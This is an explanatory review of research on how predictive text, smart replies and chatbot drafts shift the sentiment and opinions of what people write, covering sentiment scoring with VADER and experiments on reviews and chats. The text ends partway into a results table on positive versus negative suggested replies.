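# AI writing suggestions that shift the sentiment and opinions of what people write

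## How writing suggestions work and how the sentiment of text is scored

A writing assistant is software that suggests text to a person who is writing. It may suggest the next word above a phone keyboard, a reply under an email, or a complete draft in a chat window. Developers built these tools to save people effort, but the suggestions can also change what people write, and perhaps what they think. Researchers have run experiments on this side effect since 2018.

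*Sentiment Bias in Predictive Text Recommendations Results in Biased Writing* (Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos, 2018) points out that when someone starts a sentence in a restaurant review with "The", a phone keyboard could suggest "best", "worst" or "food". All three are grammatical, but each leads to a different sentence. A diner who only meant to describe the noodles may tap "best" because it is offered, and then has to finish a sentence of praise. Earlier research on composition, reviewed in the same paper, found that writers plan only a few words ahead, so a suggestion can easily appear before the writer has decided what the sentence will say.

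Designers had little chance of noticing this because of how they tested their keyboards. Arnold (2020), in *Impacts of Predictive Text on Writing Content*, observes that in almost all studies of text entry, participants type a fixed text they are given. This procedure measures speed and errors well enough, but it cannot detect an effect on content because the experimenter has already chosen what participants will write.

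### Four forms of help

A phrase suggestion is a sequence of several words shown above a phone keyboard. In the keyboard that Arnold and colleagues built, each suggestion box shows one word, with a preview of the rest of the phrase underneath. Tapping the box inserts that word, and each further tap inserts the next one, so a writer can accept the whole phrase in a second or two or stop partway through. Single-word predictions are older and more common, and Android and iOS phones have them on by default.

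A smart reply is a short, complete answer to a message, which the user can send or insert by pressing a button. Hohenstein, DiFranzo and colleagues (2021) used smart replies such as "I like it" and "I can't agree more" in their experiments for *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*. They put algorithmic responses at 12% of the messages sent through Gmail, or about 6.7 billion emails a day.

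Inline suggestions appear at the cursor and continue the sentence being written. The writer can accept the suggestion, accept and edit it, or ignore it and keep typing. A well-known example is Google's Smart Compose, which suggests phrases on computers and phones. Some programs show nothing when the predicted words are too uncertain, so the writer mostly sees predictions that are more likely to be right.

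The fourth form is the whole draft or rewrite. The person gives a chatbot an instruction ("write a complaint to my landlord") or a text to improve, and the chatbot returns a finished piece. The person does more reading and approving than writing. Acceptance means that the writer takes over suggested text in whole or in part, and how much this involves differs across the four forms. Tapping a keyboard suggestion adds a single word, but accepting a draft with one click can add several hundred words and every judgment they contain.

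### Ranking by probability

Behind all four forms there is usually a language model, a program that estimates which words are likely to come next and generates text from those estimates. The one in the 2018 restaurant study was of a simple and old type, a 5-gram model. It looks at the last four words and estimates, from counts in a large collection of Yelp reviews, how probable each possible fifth word is. The probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given what came before:

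P(w₁ w₂ w₃ | context) = P(w₁ | context) × P(w₂ | context, w₁) × P(w₃ | context, w₁, w₂)

The program picks the three most probable next words, one for each box on the screen. It then extends each word into a likely phrase using beam search, which keeps only the few most probable partial phrases at each step.

Suppose that of every 100 reviews in the training text containing the words "The service was", 30 continue with "great", 20 with "excellent", 15 with "good" and 12 with "slow", and the rest continue with rarer words. A keyboard with three suggestion boxes will show "great", "excellent" and "good" to everyone who types those words, and will never show "slow", although 12 of the 100 reviewers wrote it. The ranking therefore exaggerates the majority view and leaves out the minority one, because the three most common continuations fill the boxes every time.

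Arnold and colleagues make the same point more generally. When two phrases are equally relevant, the model favours the one from the more common kind of text because it is more frequent. They add that a model with few examples of some kind of writing also predicts that kind less accurately. Online reviews contain more praise than complaint, and the phrases their model produced also tended to be positive.

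Current chatbots run on far larger models that take in much more of the preceding text, but they too write by predicting what comes next. They usually pick each word partly at random, favoring likelier words, instead of always taking the likeliest. Developers also train them on human judgments of their answers, so a habit such as cheerfulness may come from that later training as well as from the text they first learned from.

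Arnold sorts the biases in predictive text by their source. Some bias is inherent in the design, because a program that offers the likeliest words will steer people toward likely words on any subject. In an experiment on image captions, people who saw word suggestions wrote shorter captions, with fewer words that the model would not have predicted. Suggesting phrases reduced the number of unexpected words even more than suggesting single words did. Other bias, which Arnold calls emergent, comes from the training text and how the algorithm handles it, as in the restaurant example. Designers can also add bias on purpose, for example to make an online forum more civil or to spread disinformation.

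Experimenters often tilt suggestions deliberately so that they can compare people who got opposite versions. Such an experiment measures what a tilt does to writers, but not how strongly the assistants on sale lean or in which direction. Arnold found that writers typically rejected suggestions that differed systematically from the most likely text, because they saw them as irrelevant. For example, a writer is unlikely to accept a negative phrase in the middle of a glowing sentence. To be effective, tilted suggestions have to stay within what the writer might plausibly have said anyway, which may also make the tilt hard to spot.

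### Three ways to score sentiment

To find out whether suggestions make writing more positive, researchers score its sentiment, meaning how positive or negative it is. The scores come from human raters, word lists, or trained classifiers.

The most direct way to score sentiment is to ask people. To check their model's phrases, Arnold and colleagues showed crowd workers two short texts side by side and asked which was more positive, or whether neither was. Three workers judged each pair, and the majority decided. Comparing two texts is easier than rating one out of five, because raters don't need a consistent idea of what a three means. People can also recognise irony and understand context, but they are slow and cost money. Because they disagree with one another, a study needs several raters per text.

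To build a word list, raters score single words once, and a program can then score any text by looking up its words. There are many such lists, and the survey *Sentiment Analysis* (2020) describes one with about 2,500 English terms and another with about 20,000. Some lists only sort words into positive and negative. *VADER* (Hutto and Gilbert, 2014) notes that such a list gives "The food here is exceptional" and "The food here is okay" the same score, because each contains one positive word. A study of writing suggestions that used this kind of list could miss the whole effect if the assistant mainly turned mild praise into strong praise.

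VADER, the tool that Hutto and Gilbert built for social media posts, records how strongly positive or negative each word is. They collected over 9,000 candidate words, abbreviations and emoticons and had ten people rate each one from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive). They kept about 7,500 items whose average rating was not zero and whose ratings did not vary too widely, and used the average as the item's score. The blog post *VADER* reproduces raw lines from the file, which show how closely the raters agreed. For "love", eight raters chose 3 and two chose 4, so its score is 3.2. For "hate", the ratings ran from −1 to −4, with an average of −2.7.

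To score a text, the program adds up the scores of the listed words in it, after some adjustments, and squeezes the sum x into the range from −1 to +1. The result is the compound score. The source code, Hutto, Klein and colleagues' *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*, gives the formula:

compound = x / √(x² + 15)

On the published list, "okay" has a value of 0.9 and "great" has 3.1. The other words in "The food was okay" add nothing, so x = 0.9 and the score is 0.9 / √(0.81 + 15) = 0.9 / 3.98, or about 0.23. For "The food was great," the score is 3.1 / √(9.61 + 15) = 3.1 / 4.96, or about 0.62. For the same meal, a diner who would have typed "okay" but taps "great" instead raises the review's score by 0.40.

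The adjustments deal with a few features of grammar. A negation such as "not" shortly before a word multiplies that word's score by −0.74. "Very" or "really" directly before a word strengthens it by 0.293, and each exclamation mark, up to four, strengthens the total by 0.292. If the text contains "but", the program halves the scores before it and multiplies those after it by 1.5. These rules give the following results:

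| Sentence | Sum x | Compound score |
|---|---|---|
| The food was okay | 0.9 | 0.23 |
| The food was good | 1.9 | 0.44 |
| The food was great | 3.1 | 0.62 |
| The food was great! | 3.39 | 0.66 |
| The food was not great | −2.29 | −0.51 |
| The food was horrible | −2.5 | −0.54 |
| The food was great but the service was horrible | −2.2 | −0.49 |

Most of these scores are sensible, but VADER scores "not great" almost as low as "horrible", and few diners would agree with that. People do seem to hear "not great" as a criticism. In *RS scores*, a separate list of rated words and phrases that uses a different scale, "great" has 7.93, "fine" 6.35 and "not great" only 3.30, lower than a neutral word like "round" at 5.35. VADER correctly scores "not great" as negative but probably makes it too negative.

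The score rises more slowly as x grows, so a second "great" in the same text lifts it only from 0.62 to 0.85, and no number of them will bring it to 1. Because x is a sum that isn't divided by the length of the text, a rambling review with five words at the level of "okay" scores 0.76, more than the short and enthusiastic "The food was great". An assistant that makes people write longer could therefore raise their scores, provided the extra words are even slightly positive on balance.

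Word-list scoring also doesn't account for what a sentence is about. In the teaching notebook *Sentiment Analysis*, Kelber runs VADER on a review that calls a product garbage and a dumpster fire and tells readers to do themselves a favor and save their money. The review scores +0.44, the same as "The food was good". The positive points presumably come from "favor" and "save".

Trained classifiers learn from examples instead of using a fixed word list. A developer collects texts that people have labelled positive, neutral or negative, and a program finds which features of the texts go with each label. The classifier can then label new texts, often with a probability for each category. In principle, it can learn whole expressions like "save your money". Hutto and Gilbert objected that the classifiers of their day needed a lot of labelled text, did badly on features missing from that text, and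 gave answers that were hard to explain, whereas anyone can inspect a word list.

VADER did very well in its developers' own tests, which used the kind of text they designed it for. Its scores for tweets correlated at 0.881 with the average judgment of twenty people, compared with 0.888 for individual human raters. It was better than the individual raters at sorting tweets into positive, neutral and negative, scoring 0.96 against their 0.84 on F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1. The tests predate today's language models, which can use the whole sentence as context. The results support using VADER to compare averages over many short messages, but the dumpster-fire review is a good reason not to trust its score for any single message.

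### Text, opinion, attitude and wellbeing

A sentiment score describes a text, and the experiments differ in how much they measure beyond the text. When the diner who thought the food was okay tapped "great", the text's sentiment rose. The expressed opinion, meaning the view that readers take the text to argue for, also became more positive, since the review now recommends the restaurant. The diner's attitude, the view they would report in a survey, may still be "okay", or it may have drifted toward the review once the review was written. Their wellbeing, which is how well their life is going and how they feel, very probably has not changed because of one word.

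The sentiment of a text can differ from the position it argues for. "Ban plastic bags" supports a measure, yet "ban" has a score of −2.6 on VADER's word list and pulls the total below zero. To find out which side a post takes, researchers need readers, or a program built for the task, to judge the argument itself. Measuring attitudes requires a survey, ideally with a comparison group that wrote without the assistant. Measuring wellbeing requires asking people about their lives or observing something other than their writing. Researchers have sometimes skipped this step. Hutto and Gilbert mention a project that used a word list to measure national happiness from Facebook status updates, which treats the average sentiment of many people's posts as a measure of how those people are doing.

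Most of the evidence on suggestions comes from experiments that randomly assign people to different versions of the assistant. For example, Hohenstein and colleagues randomly assigned 299 pairs of people to four versions of a chat program. Random assignment spreads traits such as cheerfulness and typing speed roughly evenly across the groups, so a difference between the groups' average texts comes from either the assistant or chance, and statistical tests account for chance.

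Researchers often report the size of such a difference as an effect size, d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread (the standard deviation) within the groups. By convention, a d of about 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Hohenstein and colleagues report a d of 0.352 for one comparison of sentiment between chats with different suggested replies. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 64% of the chats in the more positive group score above the other group's average, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

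## Restaurant reviews written with positive or negative phrase suggestions

In their 2018 study, Arnold and colleagues first checked whether an ordinary phrase-suggestion model favors positive phrases by default. They then biased the model toward positive or negative phrases and had people write restaurant reviews with it.

### Positive phrases from a balanced model

Developers need a large set of reviews to train a keyboard for review writers, and the sets that are easy to get skew positive. On a scale of one to five stars, about 197,000 Yelp restaurant reviews averaged 3.59, 1.6 million TripAdvisor reviews averaged 3.93, and 82 million Amazon reviews averaged 4.16, with a median of five.

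To even out the training text, Arnold and colleagues trained their 5-gram model on a sample of Yelp reviews with equal numbers at each star level. They simulated a person retyping real reviews that the model had not been trained on. At some point in each review, the simulation stopped and paired one of the three phrases the keyboard would have shown with the five words the reviewer had actually written next. Crowd workers judged which was more positive.

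At sentence beginnings, the workers chose the suggested phrase in 164 of 263 cases (62%). In mid-sentence, they saw a difference in 184 pairs and chose the suggested phrase in 112 of them (61%). The percentages are not quite comparable because only the first includes ties in its total. With ties included, the mid-sentence share is about 47%, still well above the share for the reviewers' own words.

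The suggestions' positive lean also depended on how much the reviewer had liked the restaurant. At the start of a sentence, the model offered much the same positive phrases to everyone, so they differed most from the text of one-star reviews. Each extra star in the original review shifted the odds toward the reviewer's own text by about 54%. In mid-sentence the shift was only about 20% per star, because the words already written kept the suggestions closer to the reviewer's tone. Writers also pause to plan at the start of a sentence, so the lean is strongest where it can change the sentence most.

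Arnold and colleagues repeated the exercise with another 500 pairs, cutting each text to a single word, and found no clear difference in positivity. At sentence beginnings, the workers mostly said that neither word was more positive, which is unsurprising because so many sentences open with "the" or "we". This suggests that a keyboard offering one word at a time has much less sentiment bias to pass on to writers.

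It is odd that a model trained on equal numbers of good and bad reviews would favor positive phrases. Length can't explain it, because one-star reviews were longer than five-star ones (147 words versus 115 on average) and so contributed more text. Arnold and colleagues suggest that even angry reviews contain friendly phrases, such as mentioning a friend's recommendation, and that some start with the good points before complaining. Praise may also be more repetitive than complaint, although they did not test this. If a hundred happy diners all write "the food was great" while a hundred unhappy ones write about cold soup, a wrong bill or a rude host, the most probable phrase is still positive, so balancing the star ratings would not be enough to prevent the bias.

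### How the reranking algorithm tilts a suggestion

For the experiment, Arnold and colleagues needed a keyboard that leaned one way or the other without becoming useless. Training one model only on five-star reviews and another only on one-star reviews made the suggestions less relevant. Simply showing the most extreme phrases was no better, because some were ungrammatical or had nothing to do with the sentence. The team settled on reranking, in which the ordinary model proposes many phrases and a second program chooses among them:

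1. The model finds the 20 most probable next words and extends each into its 20 most probable phrases, which gives 400 candidates.
2. A classifier estimates how probable it is that each candidate comes from a five-star review, or from a one-star review in the negative version. It is a naive Bayes classifier, which weighs each pair of neighbouring words as if it were separate evidence.
3. The program fills the three boxes with the most probable phrases that start with different words.
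4. It then swaps in more positive (or more negative) candidates, one at a time. After each swap the three boxes must still start with different words, and the new phrase must be at least e⁻¹ times as likely as the one it replaces, or about 0.37 times.

Writing S for the classifier's score and P for the language model's probability, candidate q may replace phrase p if

S(q) > S(p) and P(q | context) ≥ 0.37 × P(p | context)

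Suppose that one box holds "the food was good" and the model gives this phrase a probability of 0.0020. A replacement then needs a probability of at least 0.37 × 0.0020 = 0.00074. With invented numbers, the choice might look like this:

| Phrase | Probability | Five-star score | One-star score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the food was good | 0.0020 | 0.25 | 0.15 | Starting phrase |
| the food was amazing | 0.0009 | 0.55 | 0.05 | Allowed in the positive version |
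| the best meal ever | 0.0003 | 0.70 | 0.04 | Too improbable |
| the food was okay | 0.0008 | 0.08 | 0.20 | Allowed in the negative version |
| the food was disgusting | 0.0002 | 0.02 | 0.80 | Too improbable |

The positive keyboard would show "the food was amazing". The negative one would show "the food was okay", because the very harsh phrase is too rare to pass. As worded in the paper, the rule compares each new phrase only with the one it replaces, so two swaps in a row could reduce the probability to about 0.14 of its original value. The procedure would work just as well for removing a positive or negative slant as for adding one.

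To measure the sentiment of the suggestions, the team generated phrases for 500 points in existing reviews and scored them with a Google sentiment program that runs from −1 to +1. The positive keyboard's phrases averaged 0.23 and the negative keyboard's averaged 0.07, so even the negative keyboard leaned slightly positive. The positive keyboard's phrases did not differ significantly from the unmodified model's, so a developer would get similar suggestions by default. Most of the difference between the two keyboards came from making the negative one less positive.

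### What 38 people wrote

Before seeing any suggestions, each of the 38 participants named four places to review, two where their experience had been above average and two where it had been below, and gave each a star rating. Committing to real visits made it harder to invent a review that matched the keyboard's suggestions. Participants then wrote their four reviews on their own phones, alternating between the two keyboards so that everyone used each one for both better and worse experiences. This produced 152 reviews.

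The researchers called the suggestions "shortcuts" and presented them as a way to save typing, because they worried that people would take a word like "recommendation" as a sign of what the experimenters wanted them to write. Whenever someone began to type a word that was already in one of the boxes, the box flashed to show the missed shortcut.

Three crowd workers rated each review sentence by sentence, giving separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for positive and negative content. Separate scales make sense because a sentence can both criticise the service and praise the food. The workers agreed well, with Krippendorff's alpha (a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect) of 0.84 for positive content and 0.85 for negative.

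Positive content averaged 1.22 when the keyboard suggested positive phrases and 0.98 when it suggested negative ones (p = .0007), an effect size of just under 0.4. The difference is equivalent to 24 of every 100 sentences moving up one step on the scale. It is about 77% as large as the difference made by one extra star in the writer's own rating.

Arnold and colleagues take this to mean that people wrote something clearly positive when they would otherwise have written something mildly positive. The numbers fit that explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, in which people wrote mild compliments instead of neutral sentences about the menu. An average over sentences can't show which change occurred.

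Negative content did not differ significantly between the keyboards. This is weak evidence about the effect of truly negative suggestions, since neither keyboard was negative on average.

After each review, participants rated the restaurant again. Their ratings rose by 0.27 stars with the positive keyboard and by 0.10 with the negative one, a difference that was not significant. The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that the suggestions changed attitudes, but with 38 people it could easily have missed a difference that small. Both keyboards' suggestions leaned positive, so they might have raised ratings in both conditions. Writing the review might also have raised ratings.

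The participants liked the positive keyboard better. A survey with rating scales did not run because of an error, so one researcher scored the free-text comments of 33 people without knowing which keyboard each comment was about. Favourable remarks were more common after the positive version (p = .0008). Some people noticed the influence, and one wrote, "At times I felt like the predictions were guiding my writing."

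The positive keyboard stayed near the model's default, so people may have preferred it more because its phrases fitted more often than because they enjoyed praise. Either way, a company that chose between the two keyboards by asking its users would probably pick the one that makes reviews more positive.

### Weaknesses of the comparison

Everyone in the experiment wrote with suggestions, so although the two keyboards led to different reviews, the experiment doesn't show how either set compares with what the same people would have written unaided. An ordinary phrase keyboard could plausibly make reviews more positive than unaided ones, since its phrases in the simulation were more positive than reviewers' own words. But this is an inference from two separate results, and writers can ignore the positive phrases they see.

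Participants may also have guessed what the study was about. The researchers had asked for reviews of above-average and below-average experiences, and after each review they asked how the sentiment of the suggested phrases compared with the experience. At least one person worked out that sentiment mattered. Others may have felt obliged to use the phrases because someone had taken the trouble to provide them. A few wrote their reviews almost entirely by tapping suggestions, but the results held when the researchers excluded people who had done so more than 90% of the time in a review.

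Participants who guessed the study's purpose would not write more praise with one keyboard than with the other unless they also noticed whether each keyboard's suggestions were positive or negative and decided to go along with them. Pressure to use the suggested phrases is a more serious problem, because it would turn a small difference between suggestions into a larger difference between reviews. People at home, with no experimenter to please, might use fewer of the phrases and show a smaller effect.

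Two years later, the same team included the missing no-suggestion baseline, though in a different task. In the caption experiment mentioned earlier, from *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing* (Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos, 2020), 109 people wrote 1,308 photo captions. Each person wrote four captions with single-word suggestions always on, four with none, and four with suggestions that appeared only when the model was fairly confident. Captions averaged 13.9 words with suggestions always on and 14.6 with none.

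The team counted a word as predictable if the keyboard would have offered it before the writer typed its first letter. They applied this test to every caption, including those written with suggestions off, so the measure depended only on the text. Captions written with suggestions always on contained about one fewer unpredictable word than captions written without them (5.6 versus 6.7).

Arnold and colleagues suggest that people left words out because the keyboard sometimes offered a later word first. Someone about to type "green" in "a green tennis court" may see "tennis" suggested, tap it, and leave out the colour. In 69% of the captions written without suggestions, the keyboard would have offered the word after next at least once. An unplanned follow-up analysis suggested that people used fewer adjectives, especially colour words, when suggestions were on.

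So single-word suggestions can change what people write, compared with no suggestions, even though those in the restaurant study had no clear lean in sentiment. The caption study did not measure sentiment, and a photograph of a baseball player gives people less to be positive about than a dinner does. Participants' preferences in the caption study also followed the same pattern. When asked which keyboard had helped most with accuracy, specificity and speed, they named the one with constant suggestions 206 times and the one with none 20 times.

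### Writers thinking aloud

Neither experiment shows how people decide whether to accept a suggested phrase. In *How do people interact with biased text prediction models while writing?*, Bhat, Agashe and Joshi (2021) ran a pilot in which six people reviewed films. The researchers further trained separate versions of GPT-2, an early large language model from OpenAI, on positive, negative or mixed film reviews. Each writer rated the film, and independent readers later tried to guess that rating from the review alone.

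| Tilt of the suggestions | Writer's rating | Readers' guess |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 7 | 7.7 |
| Positive | 3 | 2.3 |
| Positive | 2 | 1.7 |
| Negative | 6 | 6.7 |
| Negative | 6 | 5.3 |
| Neutral | 10 | 9.3 |

The guesses are all within 0.7 of the writer's rating, and under both tilts some are too high and others too low. Six reviews are too few to rule out an effect, but they show no sign that the tilt hid the writer's verdict from readers. This is compatible with the restaurant result, because a reader can tell that someone disliked a film even if the review contains a few extra compliments.

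Writers in the pilot also accepted many phrases and then deleted parts of them, perhaps because the phrases did not suit their argument. Counting accepted phrases would therefore overstate the influence of the suggestions. It can also understate that influence, since some writers rejected a phrase and used its words later.

In a later, larger study, *Interacting with next-phrase suggestions*, Bhat, Agashe and colleagues (2022) asked 14 people in India, all fluent in English as an additional language, to review one film without suggestions and then another with them. The suggestions came from two versions of GPT-2, one trained on reviews averaging 8.5 out of 10 and the other on reviews averaging 2.5. A separate classifier rated 78% of the negative model's phrases as negative, so this study had the truly negative suggestions that the restaurant experiment lacked. The participants thought aloud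 as they wrote and afterwards explained their choices while watching a recording of the session.

The researchers subtracted the average rating of the training reviews from the writer's rating. When the two ratings were close, writers generally noticed no bias in the suggestions. One writer who hated the film and got the negative model described the session as a conversation in which both sides were hating on the film together.

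The suggestions' influence was clearest when they differed only slightly from the writer's own opinion. One writer, who rated a film 8, began by complaining about its pace, but after seeing the positive suggestions decided "I'm being too much of a downer" and switched to praising the plot. Another, who rated a film 5, received negative suggestions and believed they reflected what the internet thought of the film. This writer grew steadily harsher and said afterwards that the review would have been more positive without the suggestions.

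Suggestions that differed greatly from a writer's opinion mostly caused irritation. Writers dismissed the phrases or accepted them and reversed their meaning. For example, one writer kept most of a compliment but changed its last word from "interesting" to "tiresome". One person who had first called a film "okay-ish" became so annoyed by the repeated suggestions of praise that the review turned decidedly negative.

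This would help explain why the restaurant experiment found an effect. Its reranking rule kept every phrase close to what the model predicted, so few suggestions would have differed enough from the writer's view to provoke resistance. The case of the writer who grew harsher also suggests that negative phrases can make people write more negatively when the phrases really are negative.

These are only a handful of cases, and the groups are not sharply defined. The writer who gave 8 was only half a point from the model's average, and someone equally close could have been counted as agreeing with it. Everyone also wrote the unaided review first, so practice and the choice of film could explain some of the differences between a person's two reviews. At least one writer who disagreed mildly resisted the model's influence, changing "the movie is just boring" to "the movie did get boring to watch".

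Bhat and colleagues ask whether the suggestions in the restaurant study changed the writers' wording or their ideas. Their own sessions include examples of both. Two writers used the same stock phrase about "top-notch" acting, which is a matter of wording. Another had not planned to mention a film's writing but, after seeing a suggestion that complimented it, added that it was "weird", so the suggestion supplied the topic but not the opinion. A sentiment score would record that sentence as negative without showing that a positive suggestion had prompted it.

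### Reviews on real platforms

People who write reviews in a lab study know they are being studied. Reviews on public sites avoid that problem, but researchers usually can't see which reviewers used an AI assistant, so they compare periods or places in which assistants were more or less available.

In April 2023, Yelp added a tool to its restaurant review form that shows the words "Food", "Service" and "Ambiance" above the text box and turns each one green when the reviewer has covered it. In *AI in the Pen*, Wang, Liang and Wei (2025) compared 1.56 million reviews from seven American cities before and after the change, using the same weeks of 2022 to account for seasonal differences. Reviews became about 4.8% longer, their number fell by about 2.5%, and they received 3.7% fewer votes for being helpful. The text about service grew most, by around 5.5%.

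The prompts name a subject without suggesting a positive or negative judgment, but they could still affect sentiment. Wang and colleagues used a program to sort the text into topics, and the topic that became their service category was labeled "Restaurant Service Complaints". If people mostly mention service when it was bad, a neutral reminder to mention it might make reviews more negative, or it might lead people to describe ordinary service they would otherwise have left out.

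In *The Effect of Review Summary*, Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2025) studied what happened after TripAdvisor began to show AI-written summaries of existing reviews, using the same hotels on Expedia for comparison. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of the study, later reviewers gave higher ratings that varied less. Cheng and colleagues found that inexperienced users imitated the summaries, much as some of the film reviewers borrowed phrases. They also found that reviews declined, and that most of the decline was in strongly negative ones. When fewer unhappy guests write reviews, a site's average rating can rise without any individual review becoming more positive.

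Access to a chatbot seems to have had a different effect. Italy banned ChatGPT for four weeks in spring 2023. In *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Consumer Reviews*, Gu and Spann (2025) used the ban to compare TripAdvisor reviews of Italian hotels with reviews of hotels in Germany and France. They found that access to ChatGPT increased the number of reviews written on desktop computers. *AI-written reviews are more extreme* (Science Says, 2026), a newsletter summary of their later journal article, gives figures from 117,816 reviews. With ChatGPT available, there were 2% more reviews, they were 9% longer, and those with one or two stars used more negative language.

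The 9% increase in length is large, given that most reviewers probably weren't using ChatGPT yet. If one in ten used it, their reviews would have had to be about 90% longer to raise the average that much. That is possible if they pasted in whole drafts, but the comparison only measures the effect of ChatGPT being available, so we can't tell from it whether they did.

Harsher one-star reviews can be consistent with the restaurant result because the two tools are used differently. A phrase keyboard offers mostly positive phrases to everyone, whereas someone who asks a chatbot to write up a complaint has already requested negative text. The chatbot's draft may state the complaint more strongly than the person would have.

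Some AI-written reviews don't come from real customers. In *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026) examined 13.8 million reviews from 2023 and 2024 on Trustpilot, a site for rating businesses. In the week after OpenAI released new models or cut its prices, unverified reviews, which Trustpilot had not tied to a confirmed transaction, became slightly more negative compared with verified ones, with more one-star and fewer five-star ratings. Model releases accounted for most of the change.

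Lerman and colleagues suspect that firms were using the models to attack competitors, though they note that Trustpilot's filters may be better at removing fake praise than fake criticism. If they are right about the firms, these reviews are fraud and are not evidence of how suggestions affect an honest writer. But an average over all the reviews on the site would include them along with the reviews that real customers wrote with an assistant's help.

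## Suggested replies and rephrasings in conversations

Participants in the restaurant and film studies wrote for readers who would never reply. In a conversation, the reader forms a view of the sender and writes back, so biased suggestions can affect what both people write, and perhaps what they think of each other.

### How Smart Reply chose its answers

Google's email app Inbox showed three suggested replies below some incoming messages. Kannan, Kurach and colleagues (2016) explain in *Smart Reply* how the system chose them. They had found that about a quarter of email replies contained 20 words or fewer, so one-tap answers looked worth building. When they published, the feature was helping with 10% of replies sent from Inbox on phones.

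For each incoming email, Smart Reply used a small neural network to estimate whether the user was likely to reply from a phone. A larger network then scored possible answers by how likely someone was to write them in response. Like the phrase keyboard, it multiplied word probabilities, but its context included the whole incoming message. Smart Reply made suggestions for only about 11% of messages.

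The network could choose replies only from a prepared list. The engineers collected the sentences that users sent most often, grouped them by purpose, such as thanking, apologising or declining, and had human raters check the groups. They wanted to keep out common but unsuitable replies such as "thanks hon!" and "Leave me alone". Removing rude replies may have made the list more pleasant than real email, though Kannan and colleagues don't measure this.

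For the message "Can you join tomorrow's meeting?", nine of the ten highest-scoring answers were acceptances, and the other was "What time?". The engineers then penalised answers that would fit almost any email. This removed the bare "Yes!", but all of the new top ten were acceptances.

Kannan and colleagues offer two explanations. People may say yes more often in email, and when they say no, they may prefer less direct wording. Indirect wording would make refusals rank lower even if they were common. Suppose that 60 of 100 people accept an invitation, using four stock phrases 15 times each. The other 40 decline, but most of them give a specific reason, such as a dentist's appointment, so their wording varies and only five write "Sorry, I can't." The three most probable answers are then all acceptances.

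Grouping answers by purpose did not solve this. The system went down the ranked list and skipped any answer whose purpose it had already covered, which stopped it from offering three versions of "I'll be there". But it still ranked each group by its highest-ranked sentence, so a refusal that could be worded many ways stayed near the bottom.

The engineers therefore added a rule. If at least one of the top two answers was clearly positive, such as one beginning with "Yes" or "Sure", and none of the top three was negative, the system replaced the third answer with a negative one. The network found this answer by searching again among only the negative answers on the list. A matching rule added a positive answer when all the others were negative. For the meeting, the user then saw "Sure, I'll be there", "Yes, I can" and "Sorry, I won't be able to make it tomorrow".

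*Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* (2017), which describes a later version of the system, includes the same rule. The rule lets people decline without typing, but it still leaves two acceptances and only one refusal. It also does not control sentiment in the sense used in the previous sections, since a refusal can be warm and an acceptance curt.

People might not use contrasting answers equally even if they were offered equally. Of the suggestions that Inbox users sent, 45% came from the first position, 35% from the second and 20% from the third, where the contrasting answer usually appeared. People may have chosen that answer less often because it came last or because they seldom wanted to say no.

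An experiment with newer tools gives some support to the second reason, that people add a tilt of their own when they choose among suggestions. Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, put 680 Americans into discussion groups of five and gave some groups suggested replies that agreed, disagreed or stayed neutral. Of the 1,197 suggestions that people chose, 48.6% agreed with the earlier comment and 21.4% disagreed. The share that agreed was higher in discussions of a universal basic income (51.3%) than in discussions of cats and dogs (43.3%), so the tilt seems to be stronger when the subject is touchy.

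### Random access to smart replies

To study how smart replies affect conversations, Hohenstein and colleagues built a chat program in which they controlled who saw them. They circulated a first version of the paper in 2021 and published a revision in 2023 that changed some of the results. The figures here are from the revision.

For their first experiment, Hohenstein and colleagues recruited 438 people on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and formed 219 pairs. Each pair had to agree on the three best ways for the site to deal with unfairly rejected work, a subject these workers had reason to care about. The researchers randomly assigned each person separately to see or not see replies suggested by Google's model, so in some pairs both people had suggestions, in others only one did, and in the rest neither did. Participants didn't know whether their partner had suggestions or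 whether any particular message came from one.

The chats lasted just under seven minutes on average and contained 21 messages. Smart replies made up 14.3% of messages, apparently counting only the people who had access to them. Those people sent 10.2% more messages per minute.

Participants were randomly given access to smart replies but chose whether to use them, so comparing people who sent many with people who sent few would be a misleading way to measure the effect of smart replies. Someone who is agreeable by nature might both send more of them and type friendlier messages.

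The researchers got around this with a method that economists call instrumental variables. Suppose we want to know how Ben's smart replies affect the messages that Ana writes back. We can compare everyone in Ana's position whose partner had the buttons with everyone whose partner did not. Chance formed these two groups, so the comparison is fair. But people in Ben's position used the buttons for only about one message in seven, so the difference reflects a small dose. To get the effect of a full dose, we divide by the difference in use:

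effect of use = (Ana's average if Ben has buttons − Ana's average if he has none) / (Ben's share of smart replies with buttons − his share without)

Hohenstein and colleagues estimate that a partner's smart replies raised the VADER score of a person's own messages by 0.178 (p = .045). Given the 14.3%, the difference between the groups must have been about 0.0255, since 0.0255 / 0.143 = 0.178. The larger number applies to a partner who switches from typing everything to typing nothing. Hardly anyone did that, and the team excluded six pairs who had mostly clicked buttons instead of talking. The smaller number better describes the effect in the chats as they happened.

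The method assumes that Ben's buttons affect Ana only through the smart replies he sends. This is mostly reasonable because she can't see his buttons. But Ben reads the suggestions even when he ignores them, and they might change what he types. If so, the estimated effect of his smart replies would include some of the effect of his own typing.

Having the buttons also raised the sentiment score of a person's own messages by 0.026 (p = .042). Changing "okay" to "great" in a one-sentence restaurant review raised its score by 0.40, so the effect is about the same as making that change in one out of fifteen messages.

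### Positive and negative replies compared

In their second experiment, Hohenstein and colleagues controlled the sentiment of the suggested replies. Both members of a pair got suggestions from Google's model, only positive suggestions, only negative suggestions, or none. The program picked the positive and negative replies at random from lists that crowd workers had rated, regardless of what the conversation was about. A person in the negative condition might see "I don't get it" or "No you are not".

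The 2021 version gives the number of pairs as 299, and the published one gives it as 291, of which the team excluded 13 for having too few messages. The effect size of 0.352 also changed its meaning. In 2021 it compared chats that had positive or Google replies with chats that had negative replies or none. The published paper attaches the same number to a narrower comparison, between positive and negative replies only:

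| Comparison of VADER scores | Effect size (d) | p |
|---|---|---|
| Positive replies versus negative replies | 0.352 | .007 |
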